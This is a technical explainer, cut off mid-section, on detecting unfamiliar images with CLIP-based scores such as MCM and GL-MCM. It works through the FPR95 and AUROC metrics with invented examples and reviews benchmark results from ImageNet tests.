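# Detecting unfamiliar images with CLIP and diffusion models

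## What counts as an unfamiliar image, and how detection is scored

An image classifier assigns each picture one name from a fixed list. Suppose a pet-adoption website uses a classifier whose list contains only "cat" and "dog", and a visitor uploads a photograph of a wolf. The classifier will output one of the two names, most likely "dog", and possibly with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching such pictures before anyone acts on the label. The standard method computes a score for each image and sets aside those that score below a threshold.

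The names on the list are the known classes, and images of them are in-distribution (ID). An out-of-distribution (OOD) image belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a food classifier that should reject selfies and a driving system that should hand control back to the driver in an unusual scene. Much recent work detects OOD images with models that were not trained for the particular task. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Text-to-image diffusion models learn to restore noisy images.

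### Absent from the list, or absent from the training data

The wolf is unfamiliar because its class is not on the website's list. A picture can also be unfamiliar because the model's training data contained few or no pictures like it. For a classifier trained from scratch on labelled photographs of cats and dogs, these two conditions are nearly the same, because wolves are missing from both the training set and the list. Older papers could therefore define unfamiliar images as test images from a distribution other than the training distribution. Yang and colleagues also define OOD images more loosely, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

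With CLIP, an image can fall outside a task's classes even though the training data included similar images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They collected the pairs with 500,000 search queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The training data almost certainly includes wolves, but a wolf still belongs to neither class when the classes are "cat" and "dog".

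CLIP research now mostly defines OOD by the list of classes for the task. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) use this definition and explicitly reject one based on the pre-training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that the older definitions no longer describe the problem, since CLIP's knowledge is so broad that its training data has little to do with what a user wants rejected. They count an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has supplied as text. This definition suits CLIP because people use one model for many tasks, so the same wolf can be OOD for the pet website and ID for a zoo.

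This definition does not, though, protect against errors on known classes that the model handles badly. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects. In a tumour-detection task, a tissue slide is in-distribution because "tumour" is on the list, however poorly CLIP classifies it. A perfect detector under this definition would accept the slide, and CLIP's label might well be wrong.

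### New classes and new conditions

Researchers call the arrival of a new class a semantic shift. A covariate shift is a change in how the images look while the classes stay the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a paper on detection with diffusion models, states the second condition more exactly: *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) requires that the distribution of inputs change while the distribution of labels given an input does not. In the terms of *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), the two shifts are independent axes. A vision system that meets its first bicycle faces a new category; the same system at night faces familiar categories in poor light. For the pet website the combinations look like this:

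| | Ordinary photograph | New style or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | a dog in daylight | a blurred dog, or a drawing of one |
| New class | a wolf in daylight | a drawing of a wolf |

Most papers count a detector as correct when it accepts the top row and flags the bottom row. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) defend this in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, on the grounds that a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark a blurry dog as unknown. But Yang and colleagues note that in medical imaging, or where privacy is at stake, it can be right to reject anything that departs from the training images at all. Which images a detector should flag depends on which ones the underlying classifier can reasonably handle.

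In practice many detectors flag images in the wrong cells of the table. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing methods rely heavily on covariate shift, even though their purpose is to find new classes, and that a simple statistical model of low-level image features can detect covariate shift almost perfectly. So if all the dogs in a test come from one camera and all the wolves from another, a detector could score very well by detecting only the difference between the cameras. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID side of a test based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For most detectors, the chance that a known-class image outscored an unknown one fell by more than 10 percentage points.

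### How CLIP classifies from class names alone

CLIP is a contrastive encoder, a pair of networks of which one turns images into vectors and the other turns texts into vectors of the same length. The match between an image vector *v* and a text vector *t* is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

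Training uses batches of *N* image-text pairs. Each batch has *N* × *N* possible combinations of an image and a text, and only *N* of them are real pairs. Training adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the other *N*² − *N* combinations. For each image, it applies a softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers summing to one) over all the texts in the batch, and penalises the networks when the true text gets a small share. It then does the same for each text over all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion combinations per batch. They had first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Training it to predict only which text goes with which image was much more efficient.

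No list of classes enters into any of this. The list comes in afterwards, as text. To sort pictures into cats and dogs, one writes "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog.", since captions in the training data are usually sentences and seldom single words. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the image encoder turns the picture into another, and the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity wins. With *K* class names, the share that softmax gives to class *k* is

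$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\cos(v,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(v,t_j)/\tau)}$$

where τ is the temperature, which sets how sharply softmax favours the highest score. In this way Radford and colleagues got 76.2% of images right on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, as good as the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The ResNet-50 had learned from 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs and CLIP used none of them.

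The formula also forces the wolf photograph into one of the listed classes, because the shares sum to one over those names and leave nothing for "none of these". In an invented example, if the wolf photograph had a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the dog sentence and 0.20 with the cat sentence, softmax would give "dog" 99.3% at a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that Radford and colleagues allowed during training. A photograph of a brick wall with similarities of 0.10 and 0.05 would match both sentences far worse, but "dog" would still get 99.3%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Ming and colleagues illustrate the same forced choice with a tree that CLIP labels "bird". Their remedy, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses the highest softmax value over the known class names as a detection score and rejects images that score too low.

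Methods of this kind are called "zero-shot", a term with several meanings in machine learning. Radford and colleagues use it to mean that a model works on a dataset it did not train on. Miyai and colleagues define it more narrowly for OOD detection, where the method must use no ID images, either in training or when it runs. A zero-shot detector for the pet website is given the words "cat" and "dog" but no photographs from the site. CLIP's training data may contain any number of cats, and extra training on unrelated images is also allowed. A method that uses a few labelled images of cats and dogs, typically one to sixteen per class, is called few-shot.

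### The baseline from trained classifiers

The idea of thresholding a softmax value is older than CLIP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it for ordinary classifiers, which learn from labelled images of each class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". Their score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the share that the classifier gives to its top class:

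$$S(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)$$

Images that a classifier labels correctly tend to have a higher top share than images it mislabels or images from outside its classes.

The top share is misleading if read as the probability that the image belongs to that class. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top share averaged 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in softmax, which can turn a small rise in one input into a large change in the output, so an even spread over the classes is rare. But real digits tended to score higher still, and a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A suitable threshold can therefore separate most digits from most noise.

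MSP needs a classifier trained on the known classes, and changing those classes means more training. It needs nothing else, since the classifier already computes the softmax. Papers still report it as the baseline to beat.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Plain accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector, because one that accepts everything is 99% accurate if only one upload in a hundred is a wolf. Papers instead report FPR95, which measures errors at one particular threshold, and AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank images over all thresholds. To illustrate both with an invented example, a detector has scored 20 photographs of cats and dogs and five of wolves, and a higher score means "more likely in-distribution".

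| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 cats and dogs (ID) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.65, 0.52 |
| 5 wolves (OOD) | 0.89, 0.72, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Here 95% of the 20 ID images is 19, so the threshold is 0.65, and the only pet photograph below it is the one at 0.52. Two of the five OOD images, wolves at 0.89 and 0.72, are accepted, so FPR95 is 40%.

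AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a graph of the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. Equivalently, AUROC is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The wolf at 0.89 scores below 10 of the pet photographs, the wolf at 0.72 below 17, the next two below 19 each and the last below all 20. In total, 85 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 85%. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

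FPR95 and AUROC can change by quite different amounts. If the pet photograph that scored 0.65 had scored 0.50, the threshold would have to drop to 0.52 to accept 19 of the 20 pets. Four wolves would then be accepted too, so FPR95 would double to 80%, while AUROC would fall only from 85% to 83%. This happens because FPR95 depends heavily on the few worst-scoring ID images, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested calling an AUROC between 80% and 90% "good", though they warned that the labels were debatable. The detector in this example falls in that range even though it accepts four of the five wolves at the FPR95 threshold.

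Papers differ in which class they count as positive, so their false positive rates are not directly comparable. Ming and colleagues count ID images as positive, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so their figure is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Catching at least 95% of the five wolves means catching all five, which requires a threshold above 0.89 and rejects 10 of the 20 pet photographs. The same scores then give a rate of 50% instead of 40%, while AUROC is 85% under both conventions.

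### Near-OOD and far-OOD

A detector that catches images remote in meaning from the known classes may still miss images close in meaning to them. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) call the first kind far-OOD and the second near-OOD, a distinction they credit to Winkens and colleagues (2020). In their example, the known classes are the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. Photographs of house numbers are far-OOD, and pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes of animals and vehicles, are near-OOD. Several existing methods reached an AUROC close to 99% on the house numbers, while the best on CIFAR-10 reached about 85%.

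Fort and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96% with a large pre-trained network that they trained further on CIFAR-100. They also did an easier version of the task by eye, with only ten classes to remember, and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. This rough estimate comes from a few people, but it suggests that some of these images are hard for anyone to classify.

The terms near-OOD and far-OOD do not have one fixed meaning. In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the known classes only in meaning, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. Zhang and colleagues kept a grouping by content for CIFAR but dropped it for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything is close to one of them. For ImageNet, they grouped the test collections by how well existing detectors did on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness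 for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows that practice.

As a result, the same pictures can count as near-OOD in one paper and far-OOD in another. Zhang and colleagues put iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, in the far group, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as near-OOD. A claim that a method "works on near-OOD images" therefore means little unless the reader knows which images were used.

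Near images are still harder to detect than far ones, at least in the groups that Zhang and colleagues drew up. On ImageNet with a standard trained classifier, MSP reached an AUROC of 85.23% on the far group, and the best alternative that rescores the same classifier reached 95.74%. On the near group, the figures were 76.02% and 78.17%. Years of work on new scoring methods had raised AUROC by about ten points on the far group and two on the near group.

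### The usual ImageNet test

Most papers on detection with CLIP report results on one test. The known classes are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the OOD images come from four collections that Huang and Li (2021) put together in *MOS*. They picked categories by hand so that none would overlap with ImageNet's, except in the texture collection, which they used whole. The two columns on the right give the FPR95 they measured for MSP and for their own method, MOS. MOS sorts the known classes into groups such as animals and plants, adds an "others" option to each group, and flags an image that gets a high "others" score in every group.

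| Collection | What Huang and Li used | Images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 63.69% | 9.28% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene classes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | 79.98% | 40.63% |
| Places | 50 scene classes | 10,000 | 81.44% | 49.54% |
| Textures | the full set of texture patterns | 5,640 | 82.73% | 60.43% |

Papers usually report the average over the four collections, which is 39.97% for MOS, but results vary widely between collections. MOS wrongly accepts fewer than one in ten plants but more than half of the textures, even though textures seem to have less in common with ImageNet's objects than plants do. How hard a collection is depends on the score as well as the images. In the same comparison, the order was reversed for the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features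 of each class. It wrongly accepted 96.34% of the plants and 52.23% of the textures.

Results also depend on the number of known classes. Huang and Li trained classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and measured MSP on each. MSP's average FPR95 was 17.34% with 50 known classes and 76.94% with all 1,000. Each added class is another that an unfamiliar image might resemble, so results for a two-class pet website and for ImageNet are not comparable, even with the same detector.

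Miyai and colleagues observe that the four collections differ greatly in meaning from ImageNet's classes, which may make their images easy to distinguish from ImageNet's. Newer papers therefore often add a harder test that takes both the known and the OOD images from ImageNet. Ming and colleagues built one of the first such tests for CLIP, with ten known classes and twenty similar classes as the OOD images. One pair of similar classes is dog and wolf.

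## Scoring an image against the names of the known classes

MCM needs no training beyond CLIP's own, so the pet website could make rabbits a known class by adding one word to the list. Most later zero-shot detectors either modify MCM or use it as their baseline.

### The MCM procedure

Ming and colleagues score an image in three steps:

1. As in ordinary classification with CLIP, compute the cosine similarity *s*ᵢ between the image and the sentence "this is a photo of a ..." for each of the *K* class names. The text vectors can be stored and reused for every image.
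2. Apply a softmax to the *K* similarities and keep the highest value.
3. If that value reaches a threshold λ, accept the image and give it the name with the highest similarity. Otherwise flag it as OOD.

The score is therefore

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

This is the formula CLIP uses for classification, except that Ming and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1 instead of the usual value of about 0.01. This doesn't change which name scores highest for an image, but it greatly changes how images rank against each other.

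Ming and colleagues choose the threshold λ so that 95% of in-distribution (ID) images pass. This requires images of the known classes, although computing the score does not.

### What the score measures at temperature 1

Let *s*₁ be the highest of the *K* similarities. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the largest term gives

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(-(s_1-s_j)/\tau\right)}$$

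Ming and colleagues observe that CLIP's similarities between images and class names nearly always lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the differences in this formula are at most about 0.2. For a small number *d*, exp(−*d*) is close to 1 − *d*. At temperature 1 the sum is then close to *K*(1 − (*s*₁ − *s̄*)), where *s̄* is the average similarity over all *K* names, and the score becomes

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+s_1-\bar{s}\right)$$

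At temperature 1, then, MCM measures how far the best match is above the average match. The factor 1/*K* is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it keeps the scores small and close together. With 100 names and similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, every score falls between 0.0100 and 0.0122, so the score is not the probability that an image is in-distribution.

An invented example with 100 names shows what the temperature does. The first image shows a known class, and its best-matching name has a similarity of 0.31. The second is unfamiliar, with a best similarity of 0.25. The third shows a husky, and the list contains both "husky" and "malamute", which match it equally well. All other similarities are 0.20.

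| Image | Best similarity | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, one matching name | 0.31 | 0.01115 | 0.998 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.25 | 0.01051 | 0.600 |
| Known class, two matching names | 0.31 (twice) | 0.01114 | 0.500 |

The first image scores higher than the second at both temperatures. The gap is much larger at 0.01, but this doesn't help a detector, which only needs a threshold between the two scores. The husky's rank depends on the temperature. At 0.01, its two names split the total between them, and its score drops below that of the unfamiliar image. At 1, the second name has little effect because it is one of 99 terms in an average.

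At a low temperature, the score depends mostly on the gap between the two highest similarities. This gap is a poor guide when the list contains many similar names, as ImageNet's does with its dog breeds. Ming and colleagues tried a score based only on this gap, and it wrongly accepted 89.19% of OOD images on the usual ImageNet test, compared with 42.74% for MCM. They also tried the variance of the similarities, which wrongly accepted 78.11%, and the entropy of the softmax values (a measure of how evenly they are spread), which wrongly accepted 92.37%.

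The exact temperature matters little once it is high enough. Ming and colleagues report similar performance for temperatures from 0.5 to 100. This is because, in the high-temperature approximation, τ only divides the gap *s*₁ − *s̄*, so raising it shrinks all the scores towards 1/*K* without changing their order.

A simpler score is the highest similarity, *s*₁, without the softmax. However, some images have fairly high similarities with every name. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a similarity of 0.28 with its best name and 0.25 with all the others, while a known-class image has 0.27 and 0.17. The unfamiliar image has the higher *s*₁, but the known-class image has the higher MCM score because its gap is 0.10 instead of 0.03. MCM ignores the overall level of the similarities, though, so a brick wall can be mistaken for a dog.

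### The theorem on softmax scaling

Ming and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the softmax helps. It rests on an assumption about OOD images: leaving aside the best-matching name, no small group of names should stand out from the others. Formally, if *s*₂ is the second-highest similarity, there must be a number δ such that every OOD image satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq \text{best}}\left(s_2-s_i\right)<\delta$$

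Let λ be the threshold for MCM and λ′ the threshold for the plain highest similarity. The theorem states that MCM accepts no larger a share of OOD images than the plain score does, provided that the temperature is above

$$T=\frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda'+\delta-s_2)}{K\lambda-1}$$

The proof starts with an OOD image that MCM accepts. The gaps between its best similarity and all the others must add up to more than (*K* − 1/λ)τ. By the assumption, the runner-up is within δ of the average of the names below the best, so most of that total must come from the best name's lead over the runner-up. When τ exceeds *T*, this forces *s*₁ above λ′, so the plain score also accepts every OOD image that MCM accepts.

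Ming and colleagues checked the condition on real data, using 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and the iNaturalist plants as OOD images. From histograms of the scores, they estimated λ′ ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, *s*₂ ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.011, which gives a bound of *T* ≈ 0.65. Their temperature of 1 is above this bound. In the same experiment, the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points.

The check is fragile, though, because the denominator *K*λ − 1 is only about 0.1, so rounding λ can change the result. A threshold of 0.0106 also rounds to 0.011, but it would give *T* ≈ 1.05, and the theorem would then not cover a temperature of 1. Choosing a very high temperature does not ensure that the theorem applies either, because as τ rises, all the scores move towards 1/*K*, the threshold λ moves with them, and *T* rises roughly in proportion to τ.

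The assumption is also least plausible where detection is hardest. If a list of 100 names includes ten dog breeds, and a photograph of a wolf has a similarity of 0.25 with each breed and 0.15 with everything else, the average in the assumption is about 0.09, three times the δ that Ming and colleagues estimated. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem only compares MCM with one other score at one pair of thresholds, so a detector could satisfy the theorem and still accept most OOD images.

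### Results from 2022

The table shows the FPR95 that Ming and colleagues measured for CLIP-B, the smaller of their two main models, averaged over the four OOD datasets in the usual ImageNet test.

| Known classes | MCM | Highest similarity, no softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Car models (Stanford-Cars) | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Pet breeds (Oxford-Pet) | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 1.86% | 2.37% |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 0.33% | 2.22% |
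| 20 ImageNet classes | 2.60% | 13.93% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 42.74% | 69.08% |

On the full ImageNet list, the softmax raised AUROC from 83.59% to 90.77%. On the narrow tasks it adds little, and for pets the score without it was better. This is probably because the overall level of the similarities is informative when every class is a pet breed. A photograph of any cat or dog matches all the breeds fairly well and a forest matches none of them, but MCM discards that difference when it subtracts the average.

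The near-perfect figures for cars show that CLIP can tell a car from a flower or a forest, but not that it would notice a car model missing from the list. The breadth of the known classes seems to matter more here than their number. FPR95 was 7.09% with 200 bird species, but 32.58% with 100 ImageNet classes chosen at random.

The larger model, CLIP-L, raised AUROC on the full ImageNet list to 91.49% and lowered FPR95 to 38.17%. Nearly all the improvement came from scenes. On textures its FPR95 was slightly worse than the smaller model's, at 59.88% against 57.77%. These were strong results in 2022 for a method that used no labelled ImageNet photographs, since MOS, which trains on them, had reached an AUROC of 90.11%. But Ming and colleagues lowered FPR95 further, to 29.42%, by training a classification layer on CLIP-L's image features and using a different score.

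The wording of the sentences also matters a little. When Ming and colleagues averaged the text vectors of five sentences per class, such as "A blurry photo of a ..." and "A photo of many ...", CLIP-L's FPR95 fell from 38.17% to 35.23%. Using 80 sentences instead of five gave a slightly worse result.

One of the harder tests of MCM used misleading backgrounds. The known classes were landbirds and waterbirds, photographed against land or water, and the OOD images showed the same kinds of background without a bird. A classifier that has learned to associate water with waterbirds easily mistakes such an image for a known class. CLIP with a classification layer trained on the bird pictures, scored by MSP, accepted 39.57% of the birdless images, while MCM accepted 5.87%. MCM also did well at telling ten ImageNet classes from twenty similar ones, with an FPR95 of 5.00%, but it is much weaker on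 larger near-OOD tests.

### What the similarity itself estimates

So far the similarities have been numbers that happen to be high for good matches. CLIP's training loss gives them a more exact meaning. Take an image *x* and a batch of *N* texts. One text is the image's real caption, so it comes from *p*(*t* | *x*), the distribution of texts that accompany that image. The others belong to other images and come from *p*(*t*), the distribution of texts in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that text *j* is the real caption is

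$$P(j)=\frac{p(t_j\mid x)\prod_{l\neq j}p(t_l)}{\sum_{k}p(t_k\mid x)\prod_{l\neq k}p(t_l)}=\frac{p(t_j\mid x)/p(t_j)}{\sum_{k}p(t_k\mid x)/p(t_k)}$$

The second form follows on dividing top and bottom by the product of all the *p*(*t*ₗ). During training, CLIP predicts the real caption with a softmax over exp(*s*ⱼ/τ), and the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. That happens when

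$$\exp\left(s(x,t)/\tau\right)=c\cdot\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}$$

*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation in detail. The ideal similarity estimates how much more likely a text is given the image than in general. If one caption in 100 mentions a dog, but half the captions for a certain kind of picture do, the ratio for "dog" and that picture is 50.

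On this reading, a small difference in similarity can matter a lot in the example with 100 names. CLIP's training temperature is about 0.01, so a lead of 0.11 over the other names corresponds to a ratio exp(0.11/0.01), or about 60,000, times as high as theirs. The unfamiliar image's lead of 0.05 corresponds to a ratio about 150 times as high.

The ratio measures how much better than usual a text suits an image, not how common the image is, so rare things with distinctive names can have very high similarities. Suppose that half the captions for pictures of axolotls, a kind of salamander, contain the word "axolotl", but only one caption in a million does overall. The ratio is then 500,000, far above the 50 for dogs, although pictures of dogs are much more common.

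This is mostly an advantage when the list of names defines what counts as OOD, since a detector should then accept even an image of a rare dog breed if "dog" is on the list.

Researchers who want to know how typical an image is have to get this from CLIP another way. One method whitens CLIP's image vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and treats a long whitened vector as a sign of an unusual image. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, prove that a contrastive loss based on cosine similarity cannot determine how these lengths are distributed. Cosine similarity divides out a vector's length, so training does not directly constrain it. The lengths still carry information, as *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) also notes. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that the lengths rank images by typicality quite well, with a correlation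 of 0.80 with a separate estimate of density, but that thresholds based on a normal distribution are wrong by orders of magnitude. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) also warns that a model that treats all images as one cluster can give a rare but valid concept a low likelihood, so a low likelihood may reflect rarity rather than abnormality.

#### How the ratio bears on MCM

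A softmax over class names at the training temperature estimates the probability that each listed text is the real caption, assuming that one of them is. This forced choice follows directly from how CLIP was trained. At temperature 1, the softmax value no longer estimates a particular probability and instead reflects the gap between the best log ratio and the average one.

The ratio reading also casts doubt on discarding the overall level of the similarities. If an image shows a brick wall, "cat" and "dog" should both be less likely than they are in general, so both ratios should be below 1. With an ideal encoder, we could therefore tell from the ratios that neither name fits, but MCM ignores this information. Why does ignoring it help so much on ImageNet?

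A possible answer is that the constant *c* may differ between images. The derivation above uses only the half of the loss that matches each image to texts, which would allow a different *c* for every image. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal models, keeps such an image-only term in its version of the derivation and notes that it does not affect how texts rank for a given image. The term would affect how images rank against each other if one used the highest similarity alone, but it cancels in MCM, which subtracts the average similarity.

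In theory there should be no such term. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) shows that CLIP's full loss, which also matches each text to images, is lowest when the scaled similarity equals the logarithm of the ratio plus one constant for all pairs. But the paper also warns that real encoders may not reach this minimum, because the optimisation is difficult and because a cosine between two vectors with a limited number of dimensions can express only certain patterns of similarity. If an image-specific error remains, it would explain why the softmax helps on a broad list of classes. None of these papers tests that explanation directly.

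Evidence that the loss learns the ratio comes mainly from toy data. Uchiyama and colleagues invented 8 or 16 labels and drew "images" for each from a known distribution, so that they could compute the true ratios. Small encoders trained with CLIP's loss reproduced these ratios almost perfectly, explaining over 99% of the variance in every setting. Encoders trained with the loss of SigLIP, a CLIP-like model that judges each image-text pair separately, explained between 9% and 99%. Nobody knows the true ratios for real photographs. The theoretical argument also covers only pairs that could appear in training, so it gives no guarantee for images unlike anything in the training data.

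### Images with several objects

MCM uses one vector for the whole image, which causes problems when a known object shares the picture with other things. CLIP builds this vector by pooling features from all regions of the image, regardless of which ones contain a known class. If a visitor to the pet website uploads a photograph of a child on a sofa with a small dog in the corner, the vector will mostly represent the child and the sofa.

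Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a second score that looks at each region separately. For CLIP-B the image has 14 × 14 regions. They skip the pooling step and project each region's features directly into the space of the text vectors. Every region then gets its own softmax over the class names, and the local score is the highest value over all regions and names. The final score adds the two:

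$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}=S_{\text{MCM}}+w\,S_{\text{local}}$$

When the weight *w* (λ in Miyai and colleagues' paper) is low, the detector favours images in which a known object dominates. Raising it makes the detector also accept images in which the object fills only a small part of the picture. The better setting depends on the task. For example, most ImageNet pictures of stretchers also contain people, and a detector that rejected all of these pictures would be useless for that class. Miyai and colleagues use 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for datasets with many objects per picture.

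With these weights, the combined score lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 42.74% to 35.25%. The local score alone was much worse, at 73.59%, because a large object spreads over many regions and no single region shows enough of it. To test crowded scenes, Miyai and colleagues collected images that each contain one known class and at least one other kind of object. FPR95 fell from 73.96% to 62.21% on such images from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and from 38.88% to 31.12% on those from Pascal-VOC, a similar dataset. These rates are still high, particularly on MS-COCO.

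Looking for a match anywhere in the image makes false matches more likely, because an unfamiliar image has 196 chances to resemble a class on the list. This may be why the method does not always improve detection of textures, which fill the whole frame. With MS-COCO as the known data, FPR95 on textures rose from 65.10% to 72.08%. With ImageNet as the known data, FPR95 fell slightly, but AUROC fell too.

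The temperature matters for the local score, as it does for MCM. When Miyai and colleagues set it to 0.01, the usual value for classification, FPR95 on ImageNet was 50.72%, worse than with MCM alone.

### Scores from earlier layers

CLIP's image encoder processes a picture in a series of layers, and MCM uses only the output of the last. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the earlier layers could help. They passed each layer's output through CLIP's final projection, so that it could be compared with the text vectors, and computed an MCM score for every layer. Averaging the scores of three to six layers, always including the last, often worked better than using the last layer alone, though a single earlier layer rarely did.

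The method uses unlabelled ID images to choose the layers. For each candidate set of layers, it computes the averaged scores of those images and sorts the scores into a histogram. It then picks the set whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning that the scores cluster most tightly. This requires no training, but it is not strictly zero-shot because it uses images of the known classes.

On ImageNet with CLIP-B, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.27% in de la Jara and colleagues' own run of MCM to 30.70%. Results varied widely between collections: FPR95 fell from 57.34% to 25.51% on Textures but rose from 37.41% to 45.58% on the scenes from SUN. On two near-OOD collections, average FPR95 fell from 85.08% to 74.77%, so about three in four unfamiliar images were still accepted. CLIP-L showed almost no gain on the usual test, with 37.09% against 37.16% for MCM, which de la Jara and colleagues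 attribute to greater redundancy between the larger model's layers.

It is less clear whether low entropy is a good way to choose layers. A tight cluster of ID scores helps only if OOD scores fall outside it, and the method doesn't use OOD scores. In De la Jara and colleagues' own comparison, layers chosen at random did about as well on average, though their results varied much more. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on medical images with versions of CLIP trained for medicine, and found only a weak relation between the entropy of a set of layers and how well that set detected near-OOD images.

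In a test on microscope images of tissue, MCM had an AUROC of 47.25% for near-OOD images, about the same as guessing. The entropy-based choice of layers had an AUROC of 29.10%, which means unfamiliar images usually scored as more familiar than known ones. The task suited MCM poorly because it had only one known class, represented by ten synonymous descriptions. The gap between the best-matching description and the average therefore had little to do with whether an image belonged to the class.

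Islam and colleagues address this with CLASP, which keeps the similarity between every selected layer and every description instead of reducing the similarities to a maximum. It adds a compressed version of the image features and measures how far this whole profile lies from the profiles of unlabelled ID images. CLASP reached 87.54% on the same task, and replacing the full set of similarities with each layer's maximum lowered this to 79.75%. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. With a second medical model, CLASP did slightly worse than a method that ignores the text. For chest X-rays with findings absent from the known classes, its AUROC was only 65.40% with the better of the two models.

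De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Equal*, instead choose the layers separately for each image. Their small network, Voyager, uses the image's features to select which layers' scores to average. They trained it on four images per known class and about 5,000 web images of other things. With GL-MCM as the score for each layer, Voyager reached an FPR95 of 18.86% on the ImageNet test, compared with 30.70% for the fixed choice of layers and 42.74% for MCM.

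Much of that improvement comes from the selection itself. With the same layers and scores, using the best single set of layers for all images gave 34.60%, and using whichever set scored each image highest gave 28.93%. It is less clear what the network has learned. Training rewards it for picking layers that score web images low and known-class images high, so it may have partly learned to recognise unfamiliar images itself and choose layers accordingly. Either way, Voyager needs example images of both known and unfamiliar kinds, whereas MCM needs neither.

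## Adding names for things outside the known classes

The pet website could stop a wolf from passing as a dog by adding "wolf" to its list as a name to reject. Such names are called negative labels. Fort and colleagues tried this in 2021, a year before MCM, using the exact names of the outside classes.

### When the outside names are known

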